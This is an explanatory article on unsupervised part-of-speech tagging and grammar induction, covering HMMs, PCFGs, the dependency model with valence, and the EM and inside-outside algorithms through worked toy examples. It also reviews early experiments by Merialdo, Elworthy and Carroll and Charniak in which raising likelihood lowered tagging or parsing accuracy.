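# Unsupervised part-of-speech and grammar induction: when maximizing likelihood learned the wrong structure

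## Tags, parse trees and learning them from unlabelled text

Unsupervised part-of-speech tagging and grammar induction are tasks in computational linguistics in which a program has to recover the class of each word or the structure of each sentence, respectively, from text without grammatical annotation. From the early 1990s, the usual method was to define a probability model of sentences and adjust its parameters to make the text as probable as possible. This did raise the probability, but the resulting grammar was often not the one linguists had in mind.

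### One sentence and its analyses

*Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure* (Klein and Manning, 2004) uses the sentence "Factory payrolls fell in September" to illustrate the analysis to be learned. The analysis gives each word a part-of-speech tag and, in one common format, a head, which is the word it modifies or completes.

| Word | Tag | Meaning of the tag | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | NN | singular noun | payrolls |
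| payrolls | NNS | plural noun | fell |
| fell | VBD | past-tense verb | ROOT |
| in | IN | preposition | fell |
| September | NN | singular noun | in |

The last column is a dependency tree. ROOT is an artificial symbol that marks the head of the whole sentence, so the tree always has as many links as words. A phrase-structure tree instead groups the words into nested phrases: (S (NP Factory payrolls) (VP fell (PP in September))). A noun phrase (NP) and a verb phrase (VP) make up the sentence (S), and the verb phrase contains a prepositional phrase (PP).

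The tag codes come from the Penn Treebank, which Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) describe in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*. A treebank is a corpus that people have annotated by hand with tags and trees. Researchers treat these annotations as the intended structure and use them to score a learner that was trained without them.

### Why anyone would do without the annotation

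Annotation is slow even when a program makes the first guess and people correct it, as they did for the Penn Treebank. Marcus and colleagues report that after a month's practice, annotators corrected tags at more than 3,000 words an hour, but they needed three or four months to reach roughly 750 to 1,000 words an hour on parse trees. At 750 words an hour, a million words of trees takes more than 1,300 hours. Taylor, Marcus and Santorini put the project's output over eight years at about 7 million tagged words and 3 million words with skeletal trees, all of it English.

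Most languages had no treebank in 1992. Universal Dependencies, a project that publishes treebanks in one common annotation scheme, covered 10 languages in January 2015 and 186 in November 2025, according to its *Download UD treebanks* page. The May 2026 release, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*, by Zeman and colleagues (2026), holds about 38 million words. The practical case for learning without annotation is therefore weaker than it was in 1992, though most of the several thousand languages people speak still have no treebank.

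Grammar induction also had a scientific motive. Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument is that the sentences a child hears carry too little information to determine a grammar, so much of it must be innate. A program that recovers grammar from text alone is evidence against this. Klein and Manning say their system provides such evidence, but they do not claim that children learn the way it does. In the lecture slides *Unsupervised Learning of Syntactic Structure*, Manning suggests that such work might put an upper bound on how much grammar has to be innate.

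Other researchers only wanted language models that better predict which word sequences will occur. For them, hidden trees are a means of improving prediction, so a strange tree that predicts well is not a failure. Klein and Manning wanted the trees themselves, so they could be dissatisfied with a result that the other researchers would accept, even if both groups trained the same model with the same algorithm.

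### Three models

Write x for the observed sentence and y for its hidden structure. Each model below gives a probability p(x, y) to the pair.

An HMM (hidden Markov model) builds a sentence from left to right. It draws each tag given the previous tag, then draws the word given that tag alone, until it reaches an end marker. In the form that Schneider gives in his lecture slides on tagging:

p(x, y) = p(y₁ | start) p(x₁ | y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) p(x₂ | y₂) × … × p(yₙ | yₙ₋₁) p(xₙ | yₙ) × p(end | yₙ)

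For the example, the product begins with p(NN | start) × p(Factory | NN) × p(NNS | NN) × p(payrolls | NNS). Some taggers condition each tag on the previous two tags instead of one.

A PCFG (probabilistic context-free grammar) is a set of rewrite rules with probabilities q, where the rules that rewrite the same symbol have probabilities summing to one. The probability of a tree is the product over the rules in it. In most grammar-induction experiments the input is the sequence of tags, not the words, so the example's tree has probability

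p(x, y) = q(S → NP VP) × q(NP → NN NNS) × q(VP → VBD PP) × q(PP → IN NN)

The DMV (dependency model with valence), which Klein and Manning introduced in 2004, builds dependency trees outward from the head. Starting at ROOT, each head h generates dependents to its right and then to its left. Before each possible dependent there is a random choice between stopping and continuing. If the outcome is to continue, the model draws a dependent a given the head and the direction, and then builds that dependent's own subtree in the same way. For the subtree D(h) under h:

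P(D(h)) = ∏ over dir in {left, right} of { ∏ over dependents a of h on that side of [ P_STOP(continue | h, dir, adj) × P_CHOOSE(a | h, dir) × P(D(a)) ] × P_STOP(stop | h, dir, adj) }

The variable adj records whether h still has no dependent on that side. Each head therefore has two stopping probabilities per direction, one for before it takes its first dependent and one for after. In the example, "fell" continues to the right, takes "in", then stops with the second probability. It does the same on the left with "payrolls". "September" stops at once on both sides.

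Earlier dependency models did not represent valence, the number of dependents a word takes. Such a model can learn that nouns to the left of a verb attach to it, but it cannot learn that a verb has one subject, so it attaches both "Factory" and "payrolls" to "fell". A DMV can make stopping very probable once the verb has one dependent on its left, which favors attaching "Factory" to "payrolls".

### Likelihood, and one round of EM

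Without annotation, nobody knows which y belongs to x. The likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed sentence, therefore adds up every possibility:

p(x) = Σ over y of p(x, y)

The lecture slides *Probabilistic Context Free Grammars* give a small grammar under which "the woman saw the man with the telescope" has two trees. In the first, the woman uses the telescope, and in the second, the man has it. The trees use the same rules except that the first needs VP → VP PP, with probability 0.2, and the second needs NP → NP PP, with probability 0.7. Multiplying the rule probabilities in each tree gives 0.000015 for the first and 0.000053 for the second. The sentence's likelihood is their sum, 0.000068, and the second tree accounts for 78% of it. That share is p(y | x), the probability of the structure given the sentence, and a parser normally outputs the structure for which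 it is highest.

Real sums are much longer, because an HMM with 45 tags has about 185 million ways to tag a five-word sentence. The forward-backward algorithm for HMMs and the inside-outside algorithm for grammars compute these sums without listing every term.

EM (expectation-maximization) uses these sums to improve the parameters. The E-step computes p(y | x) for every sentence under the current parameters. The M-step then re-estimates the parameters by counting, as if from annotated text, but weights each structure by its probability. In the HMM formulas in Johnson's (2007) *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, the new probability of a word given a tag is the expected number of times the two occur together, divided by the expected number of times the tag occurs.

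Here is one iteration on an invented corpus of two sentences, "fish swim" and "catch fish". The tags are N and V. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that every sentence has two words with different tags, so the only taggings are N V and V N, and let each order start with probability 0.5. The word probabilities start with a slight lean towards "fish" as a noun:

| Word | Given N, before | Given V, before | Given N, after | Given V, after |
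|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| swim | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| catch | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the E-step, the tagging N V for "fish swim" has probability 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.100, and V N has probability 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.025. The likelihood of the sentence is their sum, 0.125, and N V accounts for 80% of it. For "catch fish" the two probabilities are swapped, so V N accounts for 80%. The likelihood of the corpus is 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.0156.

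In the M-step, "fish" counts as a noun 0.8 times in each of the two sentences, or 1.6 times in all. "Swim" and "catch" count as nouns 0.2 times each. The expected number of nouns is 2, so the new probability of "fish" given N is 1.6 / 2 = 0.80, and the other two words get 0.10 each. The same calculation for V happens to return its old values, and the two orders stay at 0.5.

Each sentence now has likelihood 0.160 + 0.010 = 0.170, and the corpus has likelihood 0.0289, nearly double the starting value. The favoured taggings account for 94% of each sentence's likelihood, up from 80%. With more iterations, their share approaches 100% and the corpus likelihood approaches 0.0625, as "fish" becomes the only noun and "swim" and "catch" become the verbs.

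The likelihood can never fall in this procedure, and the proof is short. For any probability distribution r over the hidden structures, define

F(r, θ) = Σ over y of r(y) log [ p(x, y; θ) / r(y) ]

where θ stands for the parameters. Because the logarithm is concave, F is never greater than log p(x; θ), and the two are equal when r(y) is exactly p(y | x; θ). The E-step sets r to that distribution, so F starts out equal to the current log-likelihood. The M-step chooses new parameters that maximize F with r held fixed, so F rises or stays level. The new log-likelihood is at least as large as the new F, and hence at least as large as the old log-likelihood.

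The proof does not guarantee that EM finds the best parameters. If N and V begin with identical word probabilities in the example, every tagging gets 50% at every iteration, so EM never separates the tags. The probability of the corpus stays at 0.0156, even though other parameters would give 0.0625. Small random differences in the starting values prevent this, but in larger models EM can still settle in a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere.

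### What the likelihood leaves out

The proof also doesn't involve correct tags. The joint probability of the words x and tags y is p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x). Training without annotation depends only on p(x), the probability of the words, while the accuracy of the output depends on p(y | x), the probability of the tags given the words. Liang and Klein (2008), in *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning*, consider this the difference between unsupervised induction and ordinary supervised learning. Only the form of the model connects the two factors, so one has to hope that parameters that explain the words well do so by using categories such as nouns and verbs.

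The toy corpus gives little support for that hope. Suppose the order is always N V, with "fish" and "catch" as equally probable nouns and "swim" and "fish" as equally probable verbs. Each sentence again has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the corpus has probability 0.0625, the same as under the intended tags. This solution tags "catch" as a noun, but further searching could not rule it out, because the two solutions have equal likelihood.

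Manning's slides illustrate the point with two coins whose four sides each have a different letter. The coins have produced 9 As, 9 Bs, 1 C and 1 D. Anyone who knows that the coins are roughly fair will put A and B on one coin and C and D on the other. Maximum likelihood does not favour any pairing, because every pairing fits the counts perfectly if the coins may be biased. Requiring both coins to be fair gives the intuitive answer, but that assumption does not come from the data.

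The intended tags can also score lower than another tagging, not just tie with it. For the corpus "fish swim", "fish jump", "catch fish" and "catch birds", the best parameters that keep "fish" and "birds" as nouns and the other words as verbs give a likelihood of 0.000103. If one tag is used for the first word of each sentence and the other for the second, each sentence has probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and the corpus has likelihood 0.000244, more than twice as high. Even a perfect search would not select the intended tags, because these sentences are easier to predict from word position than from word class.

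The cause of a failure is harder to isolate with real text, and Liang and Klein distinguish four sources of error. The symptom appeared as early as the 1990s, in tagging experiments where accuracy fell while EM raised the likelihood.

### Scoring the output

When a tagger uses named tags, its accuracy is the share of words it tags correctly. An HMM trained on unlabelled text has only numbered states, so scoring it requires first matching states to real tags. Many-to-1 accuracy matches each state to the tag it most often coincides with, so several states may share a tag. 1-to-1 accuracy allows at most one state per tag.

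For dependency trees, directed attachment accuracy is the share of words linked to the correct head. Undirected accuracy also counts links that join the right two words but point the wrong way.

For phrase structure, precision is the share of predicted phrases that are in the treebank's tree, recall is the share of the treebank's phrases that the learner predicted, and bracketing F1 is their harmonic mean. Klein and Manning (2002), in *A Generative Constituent-Context Model for Improved Grammar Induction*, exclude single words and whole sentences from the score because no parser could get them wrong.

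These scores need a baseline for comparison. The usual one for English is right-branching, which involves no learning and always attaches to the right, as in (Factory (payrolls (fell (in September)))). Excluding the whole sentence, this tree contains three phrases. Two of them, "fell in September" and "in September", are correct, but it misses "Factory payrolls", so its F1 is 67%. On Wall Street Journal sentences of up to ten words, Klein and Manning (2002) report an F1 of 60% for right-branching, 30% for random binary trees and 13% for trees that always branch left. Binary trees can score at most 87% on these sentences because the treebank's own trees are flatter. Klein and Manning object to treating the right-branching score as the threshold for success, because the baseline encodes a significant fact about English that a learner would have to discover.

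Its counterpart for dependencies makes each word the head of the next. On the example, this gets two of the five links right, or four ignoring direction. Over the same short sentences, it reaches 33.6% directed accuracy. The DMV reached 43.2%, the first published result to beat that score as far as its authors knew.

### How unsupervised is "unsupervised"?

Many tagging experiments called unsupervised gave the learner a tag dictionary, a list of the tags each word may take. The dictionary helps a great deal. Entries allowing "catch" and "swim" only as verbs would have ruled out the winning solution for the four toy sentences, which puts those two words under different tags. A dictionary also names the states, so they don't have to be matched to tags before scoring. Johnson calls this setting semi-supervised and reserves "unsupervised" for learning from the words alone. He also cites Banko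 and Moore's finding that accuracy depends strongly on how ambiguous the dictionary is, so tagging scores obtained with different dictionaries are hard to compare.

Grammar induction can also depend on human labels. In most of their experiments, Klein and Manning gave their models the treebank's hand-corrected tags as input, so the models learned without parse trees but still relied on human judgements about every word. When they replaced those tags with automatically induced ones in their 2002 paper, performance dropped somewhat.

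## Tagging accuracy during training: the experiments of Merialdo and Elworthy

In 1992, a dictionary and untagged text seemed to be enough to train an accurate tagger. *A Practical Part-of-Speech Tagger*, by Cutting, Kupiec and colleagues, presented an HMM tagger from Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. After eight iterations of EM on half of the Brown corpus, about 500,000 words of American English, it correctly tagged 96% of the words in the other half. This was about as accurate as the best taggers of the time, including some trained on hand-tagged text.

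The 96% result depended on human knowledge as well as raw text. The dictionary and the tagset came from the annotated version of the same corpus. Users could also bias the program's starting probabilities by hand. The word "to", for example, can be an infinitive marker or a preposition, and no other word in the dictionary had either tag. Without such a bias, EM could not have told the two tags apart, for the same reason it never separates N and V in the toy corpus when they start out identical. A user could fix this by making the infinitive marker likely to precede an uninflected verb.

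Elworthy (1994), in *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?*, complained that nobody could tell how much of the success was due to these biases, and that Cutting and colleagues had not compared their result with a tagger trained on hand-tagged text without EM. Later users of the Xerox tagger found that the biases mattered a lot. Chanod and Tapanainen, in *Tagging French*, trained it on French with only a dictionary and raw text, and it tagged 13% of words wrong. They then spent about a month writing biases and tuning, which reduced the error to 3.2% on a new text. Adding two more linguistically sensible biases corrected one problem sentence but raised the overall error rate by more than half. For German, Feldweg, in *Implementation and evaluation of a German HMM for POS disambiguation*, measured 14.11% error without biases and 3.33% with 67 of them. He was also frustrated that EM sometimes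 trained away the linguistic knowledge he had put into the starting values.

To see that happen, one has to score the tagger after every iteration and not just at the end.

### Merialdo's ten iterations

Merialdo (1994), in *Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model*, used 42,186 hand-tagged sentences from the Associated Press, about a million words. He reduced the original 159 tags to 76, kept 2,000 sentences for testing and used the other 40,186 for training. His HMM conditions each tag on the previous two. His dictionary lists every tag that the annotators gave each word anywhere in the corpus, including the test sentences. Merialdo called this dictionary optimal for these data, since it leaves out tags that a word can take in English but never takes in this text.

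All the EM runs used the words of the 40,186 training sentences without their tags, and differed only in their starting points. One run started from uniform probabilities, so it had no information beyond the dictionary. For the others, Merialdo estimated the probabilities from counts in some number of hand-tagged sentences, smoothed them a little, and then ran EM from there. The table gives the percentage of test words tagged correctly.

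| EM iterations | Uniform start | 100 tagged sentences | 2,000 tagged sentences | All 40,186 tagged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 95.4 | 97.0 |
| 1 | 80.5 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| 2 | 81.8 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 93.1 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| 5 | 84.8 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| 7 | 85.8 | 92.8 | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| 10 | 86.6 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

The 77.0% at the top left is the accuracy of random guessing, which is high because almost half of the words have only one possible tag and another quarter have two. From there EM improves accuracy at every iteration, but it never reaches the 90.0% that Merialdo got from counts in 100 tagged sentences, even in a run with several times as many iterations as the table shows. Starting from 100 tagged sentences, EM adds three points in three iterations and then starts to lose them. Starting from the full annotation, it lowers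 accuracy from the first iteration. The drop from 97.0% to 95.2% raises the number of wrong words by 60%, from 1,365 to 2,183.

Merialdo measures the model's fit to the words by perplexity, which restates the likelihood as the average number of equally probable candidates for each word. He plots it only for the uniform start, where perplexity and tagging error fall together. EM cannot have lowered the likelihood of the training text in the other runs either, yet the share of correct tags on the test sentences fell.

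A little algebra makes the last column less surprising. Let y* be the correct tags of the training text x. Their probability given the words is

p(y* | x) = p(x, y*) / p(x)

Counting in tagged text yields the parameters that maximize the numerator, p(x, y*). EM then changes those parameters to increase the denominator, p(x). Because the numerator cannot exceed its starting value, p(y* | x) falls as soon as p(x) rises, and it can never return to its starting value. This argument is exact only for unsmoothed counts and for the tagging of the training text as a whole. Merialdo smoothed his counts and scored individual words in other sentences, so accuracy did not have to drop, but EM was still going to move probability from the correct tagging of the training text to other taggings.

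Merialdo also tried fixing some of the model's probabilities during training. When he kept the tag probabilities for each of the 1,000 most frequent words at their counted values, the tagger made 1,784 errors after ten iterations instead of 2,183. This prevented about half of the added errors, so much of the damage came from EM changing the tag probabilities of common words. Fixing the overall frequency of each tag hardly helped. In a model where each tag depends only on the previous one, it reduced the errors from 2,196 to 2,141.

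### Elworthy's degraded starting points

Merialdo varied the amount of annotation behind the starting point, which changes the word probabilities and the tag-sequence probabilities together. Elworthy separated them. He trained an HMM on hand-tagged text and then deliberately spoiled one part of it or both:

| Label | What the starting model contains |
|---|---|
| D0 | Word probabilities counted from tagged text |
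| D1 | The tags of each word in the right order of frequency, but with unreliable values |
| D2 | Probabilities based on how common each tag is overall, regardless of the word |
| D3 | Only the list of tags each word may take |
| T0 | Transition probabilities counted from tagged text |
| T1 | The same probability for every transition |

Elworthy scored only ambiguous words, those with more than one possible tag, because a tagger cannot get the others wrong. This makes his figures look worse than Merialdo's. If a fraction a of the words is ambiguous and the tagger gets a share p of them right, its accuracy on all words is 1 − a + pa. In one of his test texts, 32.35% of the words were ambiguous, so 95.96% on his measure corresponds to 98.69% overall.

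In a first experiment, Elworthy ran thirty iterations of EM on texts from the LOB corpus of British English and recorded the best accuracy reached. On one text, the undegraded model (D0+T0) reached 95.96%. Reducing the dictionary to a bare list of each word's possible tags (D3+T0) lowered accuracy to 92.96%, and removing the transition probabilities instead (D0+T1) lowered it to 94.06%. With both changes (D3+T1), it was 75.49%. A tagger that ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag scored 89.22%. EM therefore beat this baseline when it had good information about either the words or the tag sequences, but not when it had neither, though the baseline does require knowing which tag is most frequent for each word. The comparisons favor EM, because picking the best of thirty iterations requires the correct tags.

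The second experiment followed accuracy over ten iterations on texts from the Penn Treebank. Elworthy distinguished three patterns:

- **Classical:** accuracy keeps rising, apart from small dips.
- **Initial maximum:** the starting model is the best one, and accuracy falls from there.
- **Early maximum:** accuracy rises for two to four iterations and then falls.

Elworthy combined four starting models with three degrees of similarity between the hand-tagged text and the text to be tagged, and ran each combination on two corpora.

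| Text to be tagged | D0+T0 | D0+T1 | D2+T0 | D2+T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the hand-tagged text | initial, initial | early, early | classical, classical | classical, classical |
| Similar | initial, early | early, early | classical, classical | classical, classical |
| Different | early, early | early, early | classical, classical | classical, classical |

Whether training improved accuracy depended mostly on the quality of the initial word probabilities. Accuracy always rose with D2 and always eventually fell with D0. With D0, it rose to an early maximum before falling if the model lacked transition probabilities or the new text contained unfamiliar words. Elworthy thought that the first few iterations added entries for those words and adjusted existing ones, which outweighed the harm for a while.

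Elworthy's overall explanation is that EM moves toward a model of roughly the same quality wherever it starts, so a bad starting model improves and a good one deteriorates. Merialdo's runs partly fit this, since the gap between the uniform start and the fully annotated start shrinks from 20 points to 8.6 in ten iterations. But the two runs had not reached the same accuracy by then, and neither experiment shows that they would.

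In Elworthy's runs, the classical pattern went with the lower accuracies, so it should not be mistaken for a sign of success. In one test on text identical to the hand-tagged text, the D2+T1 model climbed to 72.58%, while the D0+T0 model began at 93.11% and declined. The runs also lasted only ten iterations, whereas Johnson later ran EM for 1,000, and a curve still rising at the tenth may turn down afterwards.

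### When to stop

Both authors concluded that one should often stop EM before it converges. Merialdo's procedure is to start from as much hand-tagged text as one can afford, run EM on raw text, and check the tagger on held-out tagged sentences after each iteration. Training ends when accuracy drops or after a preset number of iterations. Elworthy's rules try to predict the right moment from what is available at the start:

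- With a hand-tagged corpus, use it. Skip EM if the new text is nearly identical, and otherwise run a few iterations.
- With no tagged corpus but a dictionary that gives the relative frequencies of each word's tags, run a few iterations.
- With neither, run EM until it converges, and bias the transitions by hand if the results are to be any good.

Manning and Schütze (1999), in the textbook chapter *Part-of-Speech Tagging*, pass on similar advice but differ on when it applies. They say that training from a plain dictionary and no tagged text follows the early-maximum pattern, so one should stop after a few iterations. Elworthy's results don't support this. All six of his D2+T1 runs were classical, and he did not include D3 in that experiment. Merialdo's uniform start, which is the same as D3+T1, also kept improving.

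Early stopping is a standard remedy for overfitting, where a model learns chance features of its training data and gets worse at predicting new data. Ordinary overfitting can be detected without annotation by tracking the likelihood of fresh raw text. Here the quantity to track is tagging accuracy, and Brill points out in *Unsupervised Learning of Disambiguation Rules for Part of Speech Tagging* that finding the best iteration then requires tagged text. Anyone who has such text can probably make better use of it by training the starting model on it. Merialdo's starting model, trained on a hundred tagged sentences, was already more accurate than any model EM produced from the uniform start.

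In preliminary experiments, Elworthy looked for a measure that could predict tagging accuracy without annotated text. He tried perplexity, the average probability of the tags under consideration, and the distance between the initial and re-estimated models. Perplexity and average probability gave some indication of whether EM was converging, but neither correlated strongly with accuracy, and the distance did not predict it well either. He gives no figures. His perplexity sums p log p over the candidate tags, so it measures how undecided the tagger is, whereas Merialdo's measures how probable the words are. Elworthy's negative result is therefore little evidence about whether the likelihood itself predicts accuracy.

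### Possible causes of the decline

In the runs that began with full annotation, EM started with accurate parameters and left them for others that made the text more probable. Neither a search that stopped too early nor a tie in likelihood between good and bad taggings can explain this. Manning and Schütze blame the objective rather than the forward-backward algorithm, and they are right about these runs. But the runs only compare a starting point with the models EM reached from it, so some other parameters with an even higher likelihood might have produced better tags.

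Overfitting is harder to exclude. Merialdo trained on one set of sentences and tested on another, so some of his decline could reflect poor generalization to new text. Elworthy ran EM on the same text he scored, and accuracy still fell, so the effect can occur without new sentences. But a small corpus can still distort the probabilities of rare words, and neither author reports whether new raw text became more or less probable as accuracy declined.

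Every one of these runs had a dictionary, so the experiments can't show how far the tags would have drifted without one. The dictionary can matter more than the choice of model. In *Part of Speech Tagging in Context*, Banko and Moore got 71.9% accuracy from a Merialdo-style tagger when the dictionary included every tag found in the treebank, and 93.9% after they removed each word's rare tags.

Freitag (2004), in *Toward Unsupervised Whole-Corpus Tagging*, found that the known problems with EM did not occur when he replaced the linguists' tags with word classes from an automatic clustering of Wall Street Journal text. He trained the HMM on frequent words and used it to tag the rare ones. Classes based on how words are distributed may suit likelihood maximization better than a human annotator's categories, but Freitag also changed the training procedure, so it is unclear which change made the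 difference.

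## Grammars learned by the inside-outside algorithm from artificial and real text

A tagger with a dictionary chooses among only a few tags for each word. A program that learns a grammar has no comparable limit on its choices, even when the text is already tagged. *Robust Stochastic Parsing Using the Inside-Outside Algorithm* (Briscoe and Waegner, 1992) puts the number of possible analyses of a tagged 20-word sentence at about 1.8 × 10²⁸ for a grammar with ten phrase symbols in which any symbol may split into any two. EM needs the expected count of every rule over all of these analyses.

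In 1979, Baker published a way to compute the counts by extending HMM training to context-free grammars with any amount of ambiguity. Lari and Young (1990), in *The estimation of stochastic context-free grammars using the Inside-Outside algorithm*, knew of only two applications of the method. They derived it in more detail, extended it to corpora of many sentences, and tried it on artificial languages.

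### How the algorithm works

For a grammar in which every rule rewrites a symbol as either two symbols or one word, the inside-outside algorithm computes two quantities for each symbol A and each stretch of words from position s to position t.

The inside probability is the probability that A rewrites as exactly those words. For a single word w, it is q(A → w). For a longer stretch, the first part of A has to end at some word r, so the algorithm adds up every rule and every split point:

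inside(A, s, t) = Σ over B, C Σ over r from s to t − 1 of q(A → B C) × inside(B, s, r) × inside(C, r + 1, t)

The program works from short stretches to long ones, so the values on the right have always been computed already. The inside probability of S over the whole sentence is the sentence's likelihood, p(x).

The outside probability of A from s to t is the probability that the grammar generates the rest of the sentence with A filling that gap. The program computes it from the top down, starting with 1 for S over the whole sentence. For a smaller phrase, it multiplies the parent's outside probability, the probability of the rule that joins the phrase to its sibling, and the sibling's inside probability, then adds up these products over all possible parents and siblings.

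With both quantities in hand, the expected number of times that the sentence uses a rule is

count(A → B C) = (1 / p(x)) × Σ over s ≤ r < t of outside(A, s, t) × q(A → B C) × inside(B, s, r) × inside(C, r + 1, t)

The M-step sums these counts over the corpus and divides by the total for A to get the rule's new probability. Lafferty (1992), in *A Derivation of the Inside-Outside Algorithm from the EM Algorithm*, showed that the procedure is a special case of EM, so the likelihood never falls.

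*Notes on the Inside-Outside Algorithm* applies the method to two sentences, "She eats pizza without anchovies" and "She eats pizza without hesitation". In each, the prepositional phrase can attach to "pizza" through the rule N → N PP or to the verb through V → V N PP. (The second rule has three symbols on the right, but a program can split it into two steps.) Suppose the probabilities start at these invented values:

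- N → N PP and each of the four nouns, counting "She" as one, have probability 0.2.
- V → V N and V → V N PP have 0.25 each, and V → eats has 0.5.
- S → N V has probability 1, and a PP is always "without" followed by an N.

In the first sentence, the inside probability of PP over "without anchovies" is 0.2. For N over "pizza without anchovies", it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. For V over the last four words, it is the sum of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.001 through V → V N and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.005 through V → V N PP, which is 0.006. Multiplying by 0.2 for "She" gives the sentence a likelihood of 0.0012.

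The outside probability of N over "pizza without anchovies", which covers "She eats" and the rules above the gap, is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.025. The expected count of N → N PP is therefore 0.025 × 0.008 / 0.0012, or 0.17, and it is the same for the second sentence. Since N is also rewritten as a word three times in each sentence, the new probability of N → N PP is 0.17 / 3.17, about 0.05. After one update, attachment to "pizza" accounts for only 1% of each sentence's likelihood.

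With this grammar, EM has to attach "without anchovies" to the verb just as strongly as "without hesitation", because the probability of the last noun multiplies both analyses of each sentence equally and cancels out.

The algorithm avoids listing trees, but it is still slow. Each step involves a start, an end and a split point, and the number of these triples grows with the cube of the sentence length, from 165 for ten words to 1,330 for twenty. Running time also grows with the cube of the number of symbols. Lari and Young found the algorithm practical on an ordinary workstation only with fewer than about eight symbols, so they divided the training text among 64 processors. The long running time is one reason the early experiments used small grammars and short sentences.

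### Five sentences and two perfect grammars

Carroll and Charniak (1992), in *Two Experiments on Learning Probabilistic Dependency Grammars from Corpora*, began with a corpus small enough to check by hand. It consists of five sequences of tags:

- noun verb
- verb noun
- verb
- det noun verb
- verb det noun

Here "det" stands for a determiner such as "the". Their grammars are PCFGs in which every phrase is built around one word. Below, capitals stand for the phrase and lower case for the word, so VERB → NOUN verb means a verb takes a noun phrase on its left.

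The program first listed the 22 rules that could appear in an analysis of these sentences and set each rule's starting probability from how often it came up. It then ran the inside-outside algorithm until the fit stopped improving, which took 20 iterations. The table tracks the seven rules that matter. Both the intended grammar and the final one also contain S → VERB and DET → det, each with probability 1.

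| Rule | Intended | Start | After 6 iterations | After 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERB → verb | 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| VERB → NOUN verb | 0.4 | 0.154 | 0.287 | 0.200 |
| VERB → verb NOUN | 0.4 | 0.154 | 0.288 | 0.200 |
| VERB → DET NOUN verb | 0 | 0.077 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| VERB → verb DET NOUN | 0 | 0.077 | 0.112 | 0.200 |
| NOUN → noun | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.781 | 0.999 |
| NOUN → DET noun | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.219 | 0.001 |

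In the intended grammar, a determiner belongs to its noun. In the grammar that EM found, it belongs to the verb.

Both grammars give every sentence a probability of 0.2. For "det noun verb", this is 0.4 times 0.5 in the intended grammar and the probability of a single rule in the other. Each sentence therefore takes 2.32 bits to encode, and all five take 11.6 bits. The sentences contain eleven words in total, so both grammars have a cross-entropy of about 1.05 bits per word.

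No grammar can achieve a higher likelihood, because the probabilities of five different sentences cannot add up to more than 1, and their product is largest when each gets a fifth. Carroll and Charniak call a grammar with one rule per sentence a "memorizing grammar" and point out that it always reaches the maximum likelihood for its corpus. It does so by giving each sentence a probability equal to its share of the corpus.

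The first six iterations removed all thirteen rules that belong to neither grammar and left a mixture of the two. The mixture gives "noun verb" a probability of 0.224 and "det noun verb" 0.151, so EM could still raise the likelihood slightly by moving towards either pure solution, and it happened to move towards the memorizing one.

Carroll and Charniak expected a memorizing grammar to fail on new sentences, and in their later experiments they used one set of sentences to propose rules and another to train the probabilities. This works when the language has many more sentences than the sample. It would not have helped here, because the two grammars generate the same five sentences with the same probabilities, so more text from either one would not show which grammar produced it.

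One repeated sentence is also enough to break the tie in favor of the wrong grammar. If "det noun verb" occurs twice in the corpus, the memorizing grammar can assign that sentence a probability of 2/6 and each of the others 1/6, for a corpus likelihood of 0.0000857. The intended grammar can reach only 0.0000800, because it uses the same determiner probability on both sides of the verb. A larger sample from the intended grammar would tend to remove the imbalance.

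### Three hundred starts, three hundred grammars

For their first full experiment, Carroll and Charniak wrote a grammar of 30 rules and used it to generate tag sequences, with about 1,000 words for proposing rules and 9,000 for training them. The program processed short sentences first and deleted rules that stayed improbable. Rules could have at most four symbols on the right-hand side, the same maximum as in the true grammar.

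They describe the results as "uniformly awful". In the true grammar, a pronoun never takes a dependent, but the learned grammar's most probable rule for pronouns made a verb a dependent of the pronoun. The program had deleted the correct rule earlier in the run, so EM could not recover it.

Because they had written the true grammar themselves, they could train its probabilities on the same sentences and compare it with the learned grammar. On training sentences of up to eight words, the learned grammar had a cross-entropy of 1.245 bits per word and the true one 1.220. Over 1,000 words, that difference makes the text about 34 million times as probable under the true grammar. The true grammar therefore had the higher likelihood, but the search had failed to find it.

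To see whether the run had been unlucky, Carroll and Charniak took all the rules generated from sentences of up to eight words, gave them random probabilities and trained them again. They did this 300 times and got 300 different grammars, none of them correct. They counted two grammars as the same only if they had the same rules in the same order of probability, so some of the 300 may differ in trivial ways. They did not report cross-entropies for these runs, so one of the wrong grammars may have scored better than the true one. In that case, better search would not have been enough to find the correct grammar.

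Lari and Young's experiments with palindromes, in which the second half of each string mirrors the first, also led to the same diagnosis. With two letters, five symbols and 200 training strings, the algorithm learned a grammar that generated only palindromes. Seven symbols are enough in theory for three letters, but with seven the algorithm nested only the letter "a" correctly, and three of its symbols did the same job. With twelve symbols, it nested two of the letters correctly, but it needed eighteen for all three. Lari and Young eventually got a correct grammar with seven by stopping the training from time to time, merging the duplicate symbols and giving the freed ones random new rules.

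*Bayesian Grammar Induction for Language Modeling* (Chen, 1995) compared grammars learned by the inside-outside algorithm with the grammars that generated the text, using sentences not seen in training. On text from a small English-like grammar, the learned grammar scored 2.60 bits per word and the original grammar scored 2.30. On text from a larger grammar extracted from the Penn Treebank, the figures were 4.64 and 4.13. Some of the difference may be due to overfitting, since the test sentences were new.

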